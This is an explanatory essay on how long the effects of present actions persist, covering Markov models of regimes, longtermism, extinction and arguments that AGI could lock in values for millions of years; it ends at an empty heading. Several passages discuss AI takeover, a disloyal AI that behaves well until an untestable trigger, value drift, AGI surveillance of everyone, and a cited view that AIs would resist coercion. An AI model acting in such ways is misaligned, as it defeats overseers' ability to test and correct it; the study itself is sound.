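Suppose a democracy has a 0.2% chance of ending each year (a), and a country that isn't a democracy has a 0.8% chance of becoming one (b). A democracy then lasts 500 years on average. But the difference that starting as a democracy makes to a country's chance of being one later shrinks by 1% a year, so it halves every 69 years.

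| Years later | Chance that the original democracy has never lapsed | Chance of being a democracy, if it started as one | Chance of being a democracy, if it did not | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| 69 | 87% | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| 150 | 74% | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| 300 | 55% | 81% | 76% | 5 |
| 500 | 37% | 80% | 79% | less than 1 |

The chance of being a democracy approaches b/(a + b), or 80%, whatever the starting point. A historian in year 500 might well find a democracy that had never lapsed and credit its founders. The founders would deserve credit for the early centuries, but by year 500 the country would have been almost as likely to be democratic without them.

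Most of the fading in this example comes from b, the chance that countries outside the state enter it. Tarsney calls a low chance of entry complement persistence, because the complement of a state is everything outside it. The formula gives persistence and complement persistence equal weight. Even if democracies never ended, the difference would still halve every 86 years if other countries became democratic at 0.8% a year. The gap between American policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed likewise closed mainly because states later adopted the failed ones.

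The formula can also be interpreted in terms of events. Suppose that each year, whether or not the country is democratic, there is a chance a of an upheaval that leaves it undemocratic and a chance b of one that leaves it democratic. Either is a nullifying event, since the starting point stops mattering once it has happened. The chance that neither has happened in t years is (1 − a − b)^t.

Some differences don't fade even though no state lasts. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values get better or worse at random, one step at a time and with equal probability. A reform that moves it from step 2 to step 3 raises its expected position by one step at every later date. The society will not stay at step 3, and after 10,000 moves it will typically be about 100 steps from where it began, so nobody could see the reform's effect by observing the society. The average effect persists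 because this example has nothing like the entry and exit rates of the two-state case, which pull the society back towards a usual level.

### Democracies and autocracies over 40 and 400 years

Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, estimated rates of entry and exit for real political regimes. Klimm used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. The 21 states are the scores in the Polity dataset, which run from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy and cover 195 countries from 1800 to 2018. Klimm estimated the yearly chance of moving from each score to every other score from how often countries had made that move. Countries in the middle of the scale moved most. A full autocracy had a 97.5% chance of keeping its score for another year, while a country at zero had a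 78% chance.

Klimm then simulated 100,000 countries that began as full democracies and 100,000 that began as full autocracies. Half of the democracies had fallen below zero, and so become autocracies, within 244 years. Half of the autocracies had risen above zero within 69 years. The averages were longer, 337 and 84 years, because a few regimes lasted much longer than the rest.

In the model's forecast from 2018, autocracies become more common until 2063, when they make up 34% of countries, but then decline towards 28%. Full democracies become steadily more common, overtaking autocracies in 2070 and approaching 46%. Partial democracies eventually make up the remaining 26%.

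A journalist who used the model to look 40 years ahead could therefore correctly write that autocracy is spreading and that autocracies will outnumber full democracies. One who used the same model to look 400 years ahead could correctly write that full democracies will outnumber autocracies by about five to three. The forecast reverses because the world had many partial democracies in 2018. In the short run these are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies, but many eventually become full democracies.

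After about 400 years, the shares of autocracies and full democracies are within 1% of their final values, so the situation in 2018 hardly matters. A rough two-state version shows why this takes so little time compared with how long democracies last. If democracies end at a rate of 1 in 337 a year and autocracies at 1 in 84, the effect of starting as a democracy halves about every 46 years. That is less than a fifth of the 244 years it takes for half of the full democracies to fall.

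Klimm's lifetimes call for some caution. The median for full democracies is longer than the 219-year record, and the average country has only 89 years of data, so the model estimates it by chaining together yearly moves. The model treats a country that became a full democracy last year the same as one that has been a full democracy for 150 years. Klimm tested this assumption against models with longer memories, and the version without memory fitted best. The model also treats countries as independent, although democracies fell together in the 1930s, as did communist regimes around 1990. The past two centuries were unusually good for democracy, so Klimm thinks the estimated chances of moving towards it are probably too high.

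When Klimm fitted the model to particular countries and regions, it predicted a mostly democratic future for some and a mostly autocratic one for others. Differences between regions may therefore last much longer than the worldwide model implies.

The model's assumptions also ruled out a regime that lasts forever, because Klimm gave every possible move at least a small chance, even those no country has ever made. This is sensible, since a move may be rare without being impossible, but it guarantees that the starting point eventually stops mattering.

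In a note to the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that lock-in could appear in a Markov chain as an absorbing state, one that nothing leaves. A single absorbing state is not enough to make early events matter permanently. If full autocracy were the only absorbing state, and every country had some chance of falling into it, every country would eventually end up there and the starting point would still wash out. With two absorbing states, early events could matter permanently by affecting which one a country ended up in.

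### How slowly a difference has to fade

Longtermism is the view that, in most important choices, what people ought to do depends mainly on the effects on the far future. Tarsney asks whether this could be true if the differences people make keep fading. He considers attempts to put the world into some better state, and says their value depends on importance, tractability, persistence and complement persistence. Importance means that the state is considerably better than its absence, and tractability means that people can make it noticeably more likely.

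Tarsney combines the last two into one number, r, the yearly rate of nullifying events, which corresponds to a + b in the two-state case. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which is almost the same as (1 − a − b)^t when the rates are small.

Tarsney then compares two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, which is when he starts counting its benefits.

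To estimate how much a million dollars could raise that chance, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity could raise it by one percentage point by working on nothing else for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher, but wants assumptions unfavorable to longtermism.

If civilisation stays on Earth and each year of it is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, as Tarsney assumes, the expected benefit starts at 0.00012 years of healthy life per year. It would have to continue undiminished for about 83 million years to match the health programmes. A benefit that fades at rate r has the same total as one that stays at full strength for 1/r years and then stops, so the research is worth more than the health programmes only if r is below 1 in 83 million, or 0.000000012, a year.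 Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed it by itself.

But the threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. Suppose the money raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and a future year on Earth is worth 100 times as much as a present one. The expected benefit then starts at 60 years of healthy life per year and has to last for only 167 years at full strength. The threshold for r rises to about 0.006, 500,000 times the earlier figure, even though we still assume that civilisation never leaves Earth.

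### Why growth makes the far future count

If civilisation spreads through space, the value at stake grows while the effect of the starting point fades. In Tarsney's model, settlers set out 1,000 years from now and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. They fill a growing sphere, so the number of stars they reach increases roughly with the cube of time until they have filled the Milky Way. The average star supports 300 million people.

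Once settled stars contribute more than Earth, the expected benefit in year t is proportional to t³e^(−rt). It rises until t = 3/r and then falls, because exponential decay eventually outpaces any power of t. The total over all years is proportional to 1/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r makes the total 10,000 times as large. This scaling fails when r is low enough for settlement beyond the Milky Way to matter, because stars are much sparser there. It holds again at still lower rates, when most of the benefit comes from outside the galaxy.

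The table shows what the pandemic research is worth under Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions, as a multiple of the health programmes.

| Yearly rate r | Time for the difference to halve | Value if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it expands through space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 690 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
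| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With expansion, the research is worth more than the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year, so that the chance that the difference still exists takes at least 5,100 years to halve. At exactly that rate, the expected yearly benefit peaks after about 22,000 years, when there is only a 5% chance that the difference still exists. The expected benefit can therefore be largest when the difference has very probably washed out, if enough is at stake by then.

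The rate also determines how far ahead we need to look. At the threshold, 99% of the benefit comes within about 74,000 years, and at a rate of 0.00001 it comes within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that there is some reason to be a longtermist about thousands or millions of years, but not about billions or trillions.

Tarsney keeps r constant, although it would fall if existential risk declined. He also assumes that survival stays good. A civilisation might last a very long time while its institutions and values drift between good and terrible. Saving it would then have a lasting effect on whether anyone exists, but might on average have hardly any effect on how well things go. Tarsney takes this possibility seriously, but points out that it would require the good and the bad to cancel almost exactly.

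### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Nobody knows what r is. It depends partly on how often alien civilisations arise, and plausible estimates of that differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. This uncertainty favours the far future, because the lowest values of r contribute most of the expected value.

Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation will expand through space and, if it does, only a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. If both turn out to be true, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. The chance of both is one in a million, so the research is still worth 47 times as much in expectation, even if it is worthless in every other case.

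Many people find this kind of reasoning hard to accept. The chance that the money does any good in this way is one in a million times 2 in 100 trillion, or 1 in 50 quintillion, while the health programmes would save about 333 lives. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a near-certain benefit for a minuscule chance of an enormous one, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Tarsney suggests measuring how far a decision depends on such chances by ignoring the best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and finding the probability at which the decision changes. For someone with pessimistic views about space and survival, that probability might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. For someone who thinks that expansion and very low rates are each more likely than not, and that the money does far more to prevent extinction, it might be 1 in 100 million or more. Two people can therefore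 agree to fund the same research while only one relies on absurdly small probabilities.

The smallest probabilities are also the hardest to defend. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, future people surround stars with machinery that powers vast numbers of simulated minds. He thinks it is overconfident to give this less than a one-in-a-million chance, assuming civilisation expands. An anonymous reviewer told him the right figure might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No evidence available today could settle that disagreement, and at the reviewer's figure the scenario would add nothing to the case for longtermism.

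### Effects that last but that nobody can predict

An effect can last forever and still not help people decide what to do. Harris's *Summary*, an outline of a working paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, distinguishes effects that do not persist from persistent effects that people may be unable to predict. Thorstad calls the first problem "rapid diminution" and uses "washing out" only for the second. In the two-state case, the formula is the same for both.

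In year 1,000, the country has an 80% chance of being a democracy whether or not it started as one. The same upheavals may have happened either way, leaving the country in the same condition. Or the early difference may have changed everything that followed, including who was born, who led the army and when wars broke out, so that the two possible histories are unrelated. In that case, there is a 16% chance that the country is a democracy only in the history where it started as one, and a 16% chance that it is a democracy only in the other. The starting point then greatly affects what happens, but nobody could have used it to make democracy in year 1,000 more likely.

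Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are chaotic. The weather is the standard example, and Tarsney cites work suggesting that societies may behave the same way. He therefore thinks the main obstacle to improving the far future is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence could write a book of precise instructions for the right people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

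Growing uncertainty can also reduce the weight a forecast deserves little by little. Suppose an analyst predicts how much good a reform will do in each future year, and the predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. If the analyst thinks that actions in general do about as much good as harm, each prediction should shrink towards zero. With normally distributed errors, the share of the predicted benefit to keep is

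D(t) = σ² / (σ² + f(t))

where σ² is the variance of the true effects and f(t) is the variance of the prediction errors at time t.

If f(t) grows in proportion to time and reaches σ² after 50 years, the analyst should keep half of the predicted benefit at 50 years, a third at 100 and about 5% at 1,000. This decline is much slower than exponential fading. A difference that halved every 50 years would shrink to a millionth of its original size after 1,000 years.

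How fast the errors grow determines whether a long horizon adds much. In this example, 1,000 years of predicted benefit are worth as much as 152 years of certain benefit, and a million years are worth only 495. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. If the error variance grows with the square of time instead, even an everlasting benefit is worth no more than about 79 years of certain benefit.

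We cannot tell from the forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored which is right over centuries. Those forecasts were also about what would happen, whereas the analyst has to predict what difference a reform will make, which may be harder. The calculation suits ordinary reforms better than attempts to reach a very persistent state, because a country's future becomes easier to predict once it has entered a regime that hardly ever ends.

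In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably expect anything we do now to have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. Part of his case is that we cannot tell good actions from bad ones that far ahead. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

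Schwitzgebel's point is that people can easily invent such stories and have no good way to judge them, and he isn't recommending a war. In his figures, the war's effect on survival also depends on the horizon. Over 1,000 years, the war lowers the chance of survival from 82% to 78%, and it only starts to look beneficial after about 5,000 years. He accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over the next thousand years.

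He also argues that any good effect would be negligible after so long. If there were an even chance each century of the link between an action and its intended result breaking, the chance of the link surviving a billion years would be one in a number more than three million digits long. Even if the chance of a break were 1% per million years, only 0.004% of the effect would remain.

At that last rate, about 1 in 100 million a year, the pandemic research is worth hundreds of billions of times as much as the health programmes in Tarsney's space model. The two results are compatible because about 99% of the value in Tarsney's model comes within the first billion years, a period Schwitzgebel's argument leaves out.

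### Whether extinction is a special case

People who think that most effects wash out often make an exception for extinction, because an extinct species does not come back. Tarsney makes the more careful claim that r is probably higher for reforms than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. He thinks new civilisations would replace ours at a rate of no more than one in a million a year.

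In the Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that extinction isn't so different. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. With each chance at 50%, the region stays empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems.

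This objection is much weaker over shorter horizons. Suppose a new species has a 50% chance of building a civilisation within 500 million years, with the chance per year staying constant. Its chance of doing so within the first million years is about 0.14%. Unless aliens arrived early, extinction would still make almost its full difference after a million years. By comparison, the difference made by a close referendum halves in about 50 years. Complement persistence therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction, at least over horizons shorter than hundreds of millions of years.

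Persistence is a more serious problem, because humanity might avoid extinction this century and still die out in the next. If the yearly risk stays at 0.01%, the difference made by surviving now halves about every 6,900 years, so it would fade long before any other species is likely to take over.

If an AI takeover killed or disempowered humanity, the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so someone who cares only about whether any civilisation exists would have little reason to prevent it. But if what matters is whether people remain in control, complement persistence is probably high, because people might never regain control. MacAskill points out that objecting to a takeover on long-term grounds means judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while ruling out a similar one about, for example, whether the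 United States or China should dominate the world.

MacAskill makes the larger claim that other changes could last as long as extinction, for instance if AI enforced a constitution indefinitely. Such a change must have effects that could easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably alter the expected value of the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise suggests that lasting improvements too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe might be worth more than reducing existential risk.

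The second condition concerns effects, so a durable institution does not automatically meet it. Suppose one company builds an AI system that will enforce a set of rules for a million years. If a rival would have built a system with the same rules ten years later, the company has made ten years' difference. If the rival would have imposed different rules just as durably, the difference could last for the whole million years, but only where the rules differ. Two rivals might disagree about who should rule but both ban slavery. Which of them wins would then affect who holds power for a million years, but not whether slavery is banned.

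Complement persistence matters just as much for people who want to prevent a permanent state. Suppose nobody could ever overthrow a world dictatorship, and one has a 0.1% chance of arising each year the world is free. Stopping a dictatorship that is about to take power would gain 1,000 years of freedom on average. But the world would have less than a 0.01% chance of still being free after 10,000 years. To make the gain last, people would also have to reduce the yearly risk or reach a better state that is equally hard to leave.

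## The argument that AI could lock in values for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argued in October 2022 that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four premises: people could store values without loss, make AGI that pursues them, keep that AGI from drifting away from them, and stop anyone else from interfering.

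### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues define it instead as a sharp drop in uncertainty about the long run. Some important feature of the future could at first turn out in many ways, but after the drop only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability. When that feature is the values of everyone who holds power, they call it global value lock-in, even if the lock-in eventually ends, as long as it lasts for millions of years.

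Suppose an ageless ruler of the world has banned all religion and could lift the ban at any time, but never will. Whether the ban is locked in by Ord's definition depends on whose options count, because the ruler can lift it but the subjects can't. The question is even harder for an AI system designed to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether such a system "can" make them. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only what will probably happen. By their definition, the ban became locked in when it went from one possibility among many to nearly certain.

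The word "never" also has to be quantified. If the ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing their mind about the ban each year, the ban has a 99% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a million years. The ban is therefore not locked in for a million years, although the ruler's power to decide the matter may be.

Ord's definition has one advantage. A society that has thought carefully about its values for centuries may be very unlikely to change them but still willing to. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition treats this society the same as one that rashly locked in its first guess about what to value.

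In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He thinks "lock-in" wrongly suggests that nobody can change course, whereas he regards rulers who could but won't as central cases. He also wants to include societies that keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might be unrecognisable a few centuries later, but which country won could still affect how well the distant future goes.

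### Storing values without loss

Finnveden and colleagues argue that writing preserves too little of what people value. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, about dilemmas that arise from new technology. They suggest storing values in minds instead. An AGI could spend years discussing borderline cases with an institution's founders, and later officials could start up a copy of the AGI and question it. If scientists learn to reproduce a human brain in software, the founders could leave copies of themselves. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

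Stored data can decay, but keeping several copies protects it. Suppose every stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, which is far worse than real hardware, and once a year the institution resets each bit to the value that most of the copies show. With three copies, the majority has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong about a given bit each year. With five, the chance is about 0.001%, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion.

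A whole mind might take up a million billion bits. In this example, 29 copies give a 93% chance that every bit survives for a million years, and 39 copies give a 99% chance that every bit survives for a trillion years. A horizon a million times longer therefore requires only ten more copies. Existing error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

Computation needs more care, because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest remedy is to divide the work into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. Each added machine cuts the chance of an error by a roughly constant factor, so the number of machines only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of w steps then takes a number of operations proportional to w log w. If w rises from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶, the number of operations per step rises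 by only 30%.

These calculations assume that the data are digital, as in almost all AI systems today, and that errors are independent. Errors would not be independent if a meteor hit a data centre, because it would damage everything inside at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Voting among copies also cannot correct a mistake in the original, because every copy contains it.

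The economist Robin Hanson objects, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that software is already immortal, yet it "consistently rots". Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change while it stays the same. An institution could keep making the old machines, or emulate them on new ones, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it wanted its values to last.

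### Making AI that pursues those values and doesn't drift

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could learn to align AGI reliably, given enough time and effort, and that AGI could eventually be more dependable than human officials. Designers could make a system whose only goal is the intended one, whereas officials also want status and survival. Testers could test the system in many simulated crises and might be able to read its thoughts. It would still make accidental mistakes, but it would never try to bring the institution down.

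Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve alignment but keep building more capable AI, the likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AI. So lock-in could happen even if this premise fails.

Copying a loyal human might seem easier than designing a loyal machine, but a regime run by copies of one person might not be very stable. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsiders had interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person can come into conflict, since each may pursue its own happiness.

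An aligned system also has to stay aligned as it learns. If its goals are stored separately from its knowledge, like a list in a file, learning new facts may not change them. Human values, however, seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience can change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AGI's values may be similar.

The main proposed remedy for drift is to consult a fresh copy of the founding AI. When a difficult case arises, the institution explains the facts to the copy and asks for a ruling. It can also start many copies, give each the arguments in a different order and check whether they agree. For everyday work, it can often reset systems to a tested state and have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. If a fresh copy hears a fair summary of what a better-informed copy wants to do and concludes that it would break a rule nobody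 ever meant to break, the better-informed copy's values have probably drifted.

This gets harder as the horizon lengthens. After ten years, a fresh copy needs to catch up on ten years of news, but after 100,000 years it might have to learn new sciences and understand an unfamiliar society before it could make sense of the question. That much learning could itself change its values. Finnveden and colleagues also recognise that drift can be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to new facts.

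A vote among copies removes only random drift. If 101 copies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority will practically never be wrong. But if a misleading argument gives each copy a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 98% of the time, and adding copies makes a wrong verdict even more likely.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw a signal its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise the system whenever such a signal appeared, or inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough to inspect in this way.

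An institution that still feared drift could forbid its systems from considering troublesome arguments, ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Given these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. Complete stagnation is the easiest way to do so, but it cannot work forever on Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes.

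### Whether trained values last in today's models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models' values change during training. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and often train it further to give answers that people prefer. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics through the last two stages. Fine-tuning largely set the stances, and preference training with three common methods then changed them very little.

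That is some evidence that values can survive further training, but the models' stances depended heavily on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama 3 model moved strongly towards neutral answers about immigration, a shift of 0.38 on the paper's measure. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, another set of examples, the model shifted only 0.01 towards neutrality and instead moved towards supportive answers. The models' values may also have survived further training because the preference data contained little that favoured one stance over another.

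Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and this random variation can also look like drift. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five ways of training a model after the first stage and repeats each with two more random seeds to measure this variation.

None of this shows what would happen over a long horizon. By the rule of three, even a value that had survived 1,000 further rounds of training could have a 0.3% chance of changing in the next. At one round a year, its chance of lasting another 1,000 years would then be only 5%. Future rounds may also be unlike past ones. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. This kind of drift mainly threatens AI that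 keeps learning, so an institution that kept going back to saved originals would be less exposed.

*Against Coercion* (2026) questions whether people can impose lasting values on AI. It argues that AIs would keep values they wholeheartedly identified with, which might include honesty, creativity and freedom from coercion, and would expect people to respect their autonomy in return. If that is right, constant resets and interrogations could weaken the loyalty they are supposed to protect. But this assumes that AIs will come to value their autonomy, and the designers of a locked-in institution would try to build AIs that did not.

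Values could also become locked in without a dictator if AI alignment does not adapt as social norms change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn of this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which models a population whose norms change over time while its members often use AI. This kind of lock-in would require the same values to stay in use for a long time, and companies currently replace their models every few months.

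### The causes of collapse that AI might remove

Finnveden and colleagues think the reasons past states fell could disappear. One is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals, though Finnveden and colleagues claim only that people could create one if enough of the world wanted it.

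New technology has also changed what people value. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important. The changes might stop earlier if one group became so dominant that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

Rebellions succeed when a regime's own supporters turn against it or when its opponents overpower it. Reliably loyal AGI soldiers and officials could remove the first danger, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that regimes will find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI than from people. A large enough advantage in power would remove the second danger.

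The importance of ageing and death is more disputed. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. He notes on Econlib that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao died. But Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimated from data on political leaders that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators last about 12 years on average, and most fall to rivals in their own circle.

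These findings are compatible because Caplan is discussing what a regime does, while Sandberg is discussing how long one person leads it. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin died, but it governed differently. *When Dictators Die* (2016) also argues that the deaths of the 11 oldest of the world's 55 dictators at the time would probably leave their autocracies in place. An ageless ruler might therefore do a good deal to preserve a regime's aims without making the regime last much longer.

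Ending ageing would not by itself make dictators last very long. If their average reign rose to 16 years and their risk of losing power were the same every year, a dictator would have a 0.2% chance of ruling for a century. But Sandberg's data come from rulers who depended on human generals and bodyguards. If loyal AI also replaced those people, the main remaining cause of a dictator's fall would disappear. An average can also hide rare exceptions. If one ageless dictator in fifty ruled for 1,000 years, that dictator could affect the long run more than the other 49.

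Caplan also thinks foreign rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian state wants to shield its future leaders from outside ideas, but if it does, it risks falling behind freer countries. A world government would not face this choice, so Caplan considers it dangerous, along with any technology that solves the succession problem.

### Keeping a dominant institution in power

Natural disasters could end even an institution that has uncontested military and economic power and loyal AGI to run it. Ord estimates the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is only 37%. To be likely to last that long, an institution would have to be considerably more resilient to natural disasters than humanity is now.

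Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation would be resilient to natural disasters. Biological diseases could not affect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy for the few years until the dust settled.

The institution would also have to deal with people who wanted to overthrow it. The most extreme option short of killing everyone would be to assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight computer chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost $87,600 per person a year, six or seven times what the average person in the world produces. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten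 years at those rates, the annual cost per person would be between $292 and $14,600.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might need to prevent only weapons of mass destruction, powerful rivals and unauthorised space travel. It might also have to ban AI more capable than its own, because its AI might not understand what a more capable system was planning. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because somebody might find an attack that would disable a highly centralised world but do much less damage to a divided one.

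### Whether competition would continue

An institution has to win power before it can keep it, and Hanson doubts that AI's immortality would help much with winning it. He writes on Overcoming Bias that it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, and that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria, which certainly compete, were immortal. Cities, clubs and firms can also outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He thinks a permanent ruler could come close to emerging only if a single AI very quickly became far more capable than everyone else, and he considers that unlikely.

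In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky agrees that technology could remove most sources of change more easily than it could remove competition between societies. He gives three ways military competition might end anyway. The first society to automate research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months, the main powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack.

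MacAskill develops the last possibility in the Forethought essay. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways around them. If star systems stayed easy to defend even with the best possible technology, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The initial division of space would then matter for a very long time, even if nobody intended to lock anything in. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

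Values could persist within each society too. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose designers could choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on people designed to approve of the regime. A free society could also entrench its present morals this way, if moral progress depends on new people growing up with different views. People might also alter their own minds. For example, a religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, or to obey a particular teacher and keep wanting to obey.

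These methods might not prevent change if rival societies could still defeat one another. But continued competition could also make the long run predictable. Karnofsky takes Hanson's view to imply a future in which almost everyone works nearly all the time, because harder-working populations outgrow the others. If competition would lead to that future from any starting point, the outcome would be predictable but would not depend on what people do now. Karnofsky also describes a third kind of future, in which people deliberately preserve diversity and some randomness so that neither governments nor competition can determine everything.

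MacAskill has proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes time to work out what a good future would be. He has also suggested that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that an authority strong enough to enforce these precautions could impose its own values permanently.

### Moral reflection and aliens

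The values of different institutions might converge even without competition. If there are moral truths that anyone would discover after enough thought, institutions with very different founding values could end up behaving similarly. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would then be false for any institution willing to follow philosophical arguments wherever they led. It would still be true for an institution that refused, which could keep even incoherent values as long as it prevented anyone from examining them. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose this.

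Finnveden and colleagues claim that a dominant institution could defeat every rival except perhaps an alien civilisation, which might be just as powerful when the two first met. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that nobody could lock in values forever. Finnveden and colleagues also expect a first encounter to be billions of years away, so the objection matters little over a million years but a lot over a trillion. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will probably put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled a whole cluster of galaxies by then would never meet another outsider.

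### What each horizon requires

| Time horizon | What an institution needs | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues that this is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Supporters who stay loyal, and no successful invasion | No separate estimate |
| 100 years | Also reliable successors or an ageless ruler, and checks on drift if AI is in charge | No separate estimate |
| 1 million years | Also protection against rare disasters, error correction, and either AI that learns without drifting or a society that stops changing | Especially confident, for a civilisation on Earth |
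| 1 trillion years | Also a way to leave Earth, no defeat by aliens, and no unforeseen physical event that destroys everything | At least 20%, and more likely than not if aliens are left out |

An empire like those Arbesman studied already has a 96% chance of lasting ten years, so AGI is hardly necessary for stability at the shortest horizon. The historical chance of lasting a century is 63%, and loyal AI might raise it well above that, even if its values drifted slowly.

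An institution that could last a million years could also last a hundred, so Finnveden and colleagues should be at least as confident about shorter periods. But they do not claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI existed, since people might need more time to develop AI with sufficiently stable goals.

They are most confident that values could be locked in for a million years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without any growth or new technology. Longer horizons require a society that can travel between stars. They think their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption are solid, but are less sure about aligning AI and stopping drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

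The hazards from all these sources add up. If the institution had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of losing its values through drift, and the same chance of being destroyed by a natural disaster, it would have a 14% chance of lasting a million years with its values intact.

### Whether anyone would build it

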